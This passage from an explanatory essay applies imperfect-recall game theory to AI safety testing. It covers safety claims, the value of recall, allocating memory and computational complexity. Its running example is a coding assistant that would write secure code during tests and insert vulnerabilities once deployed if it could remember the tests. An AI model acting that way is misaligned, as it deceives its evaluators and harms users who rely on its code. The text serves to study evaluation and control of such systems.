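for a probability x. With ε = 0.1, its maximum is 8.1, at x = 1. But the payoff falls at first as x rises from 0, so both gradient descent and regret matching go to x = 0 if they start on that slope, and they earn only 0.1. When k = 100, a random start leads there about 98% of the time. In other examples, one family of methods finds the optimum and the other gets stuck, so running both is a useful check but not a guarantee.

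### What a safety claim needs

An evaluator might want to claim that no misaligned system with given payoffs would get more than a certain amount. A first-order method cannot establish this, because it gives only the payoff of the strategy it found, and a better one may exist. Agreement between several methods is some evidence for the claim, but they may all have missed the same better strategy, far from the ones they found.

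Gurobi can close the gap on small problems. Another approach is to prove that the payoff is concave (its graph never curves upwards), because every first-order optimum is then a best plan. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) applies certificates of concavity to imperfect-recall games, but shows that checking for concavity is hard in general. The approach fails even in simple cases when tests are repeated. With R = 1, the payoff for one test, γ(1 − 2γ), is concave, but the payoff for two tests, γ²(1 − 2γ), curves upwards when γ is below 1/6.

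A strategy can also have a payoff close to the optimum but lead to very different behaviour from the best strategy. Without clues, the best strategy for the coding assistant with 1,000 tests and one real task has a payoff of less than 0.0004 and passes the tests 37% of the time. Always writing vulnerable code has a payoff of 0 and never passes. A program that accepted any payoff within 0.001 of the optimum could return either strategy.

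Bounding the harm directly is often better. The earlier bound on the expected number of vulnerabilities does this, and it holds whatever the system's goals are. The harm is also a polynomial in the system's probabilities, so finding its exact maximum can be just as hard, but any proven upper bound is enough for a safety claim.

The system may find a good strategy even though computing the best one is NP-hard, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case across all games and the game in a given test may be easy. The system may also have learned a good strategy in training that the evaluator's search missed.

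### What memory is worth

The same calculations show how much a player loses by forgetting. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) defines the value of recall as a player's payoff with perfect recall divided by its payoff without it. Perfect recall lets the player remember everything it once knew but gives it no other information, such as the result of a coin toss that was always hidden from it.

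If the absentminded driver could remember whether he had passed a junction, he would always get home and earn 4. His best plan without memory earns 4/3 on average, so his value of recall, the ratio of the two payoffs, is 3.

The ratio has no upper limit across all games for two reasons, the first of which is absentmindedness. In an example from Berker and colleagues, Lenny must choose left for the first half of n rounds and right for the second half, and he forgets everything between rounds. With memory he would always win, but without it his best strategy is to toss a fair coin each round, which succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ. With ten rounds, the value of recall is 1,024.

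The second reason is chance. Suppose Dory sees which of n equally likely options chance has picked and must name it twice, but forgets it before the second time. She succeeds with probability 1/n instead of 1, so her value of recall is n. If a single-player game has neither chance moves nor absentmindedness, memory does not help, because the player can fix every move in advance.

Berker and colleagues bound the part due to absentmindedness by calculating a forgetful player's best chance of reaching each end point. To get home, the driver has to continue at one junction and exit at the other, so his best chance of getting there is ½ × ½ = ¼. Memory could therefore multiply his payoff by at most 4. The actual ratio is lower because he also earns something at the motel. If the game also has chance moves, the limit is multiplied by a second factor that depends on how much those moves branch.

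The coding assistant with one real task reaches its limit exactly. With memory, it would write secure code in the 1,000 tests and then insert a vulnerability in deployment, for a payoff of 1. Forgetting cuts that payoff by a factor of about 2,700, so the evaluator's protection depends heavily on erasing the assistant's memory.

These limits apply only if no payoff is negative. In the one-test game with R = 1, where the system loses 1 by behaving well in deployment, the ratio is 8, above the limit of 4. Adding a constant to every payoff also changes the ratio without changing anyone's best plan, so ratios from different games may not be comparable.

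With several players, memory can make everyone worse off, including the player who gains it. In another example from Berker and colleagues, Alice can give an investment bot a free trial and then trust it with her money. A bot that cannot tell the trial from the real investment does best to cooperate in both, so she uses it. If the bot could remember the trial, it would cooperate in the trial and then take her money. Alice would foresee this and decline to use it, so both would lose the gains from cooperation.

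### Choosing what to remember

A designer may be able to give an agent only some memory, perhaps because of privacy or cost. Berker and colleagues model this as splitting information sets. Each split lets the player tell apart two groups of decision points that it used to confuse, using only information it once had. The designer can make at most k splits and wants the ones that raise the player's best payoff the most.

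This problem is NP-hard even for a single player, and even if the designer could instantly learn the value of the best plan for any proposed allocation. It would still be hard because of the number of combinations. There are about 850 million ways to choose ten distinctions out of forty, and a memory that is useless alone may be valuable with another.

### Several players, and forgetting that stays manageable

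Computation becomes harder still if the evaluator is also a player. With a single player, every improvement raises the same polynomial, so the gains eventually level off. With two players, each improvement for one can lower the other's payoff, and their strategies may cycle without settling. A Nash equilibrium may not exist, and Tewolde and colleagues show that deciding whether one does would probably stay hard even with a machine that instantly solved NP problems. The decision combines a search over pairs of strategies with a check, for each pair, that neither player could do better by switching. Equilibria under CDT with thirding always exist, but finding them is also harder than with one player.

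With perfect recall, a program can find a single player's best plan in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size. This remains true with A-loss recall, in which a player may forget what it did earlier but not what it observed, like the footballer who forgets which side he picked.

Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) extend this class to games that gain A-loss recall when their moves are reordered. Suppose Alice learns something about a die roll and chooses heads or tails, and then her teammate Bob chooses without knowing the roll or her choice. Treated as one player, the team forgets what Alice learned. Neither teammate sees what the other does, so Bob can choose first without changing the result, and the team then forgets only his choice.

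For two-player zero-sum games, *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* converts a forgetful player's problem into a larger one that standard methods can solve. The problem grows by a factor of at most about (b + 1)ᵏ⁺¹, where b is the largest number of actions available at any point and k measures how much the player can forget. With two actions, this bound is 81 for k = 3 and about 10 billion for k = 20.

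A-loss recall, its extension and this conversion all exclude absentmindedness, so none of them covers a system that cannot tell a test from deployment. A 2024 result by Tewolde and colleagues does cover such a system. They show that if the total number of actions across all information sets stays fixed, the time needed to approximate the best plan grows only polynomially with the size of the tree, however often the player passes through the same set. An evaluator can therefore add many more tests without making the problem intractable, as long as the system can distinguish only a few kinds of task.
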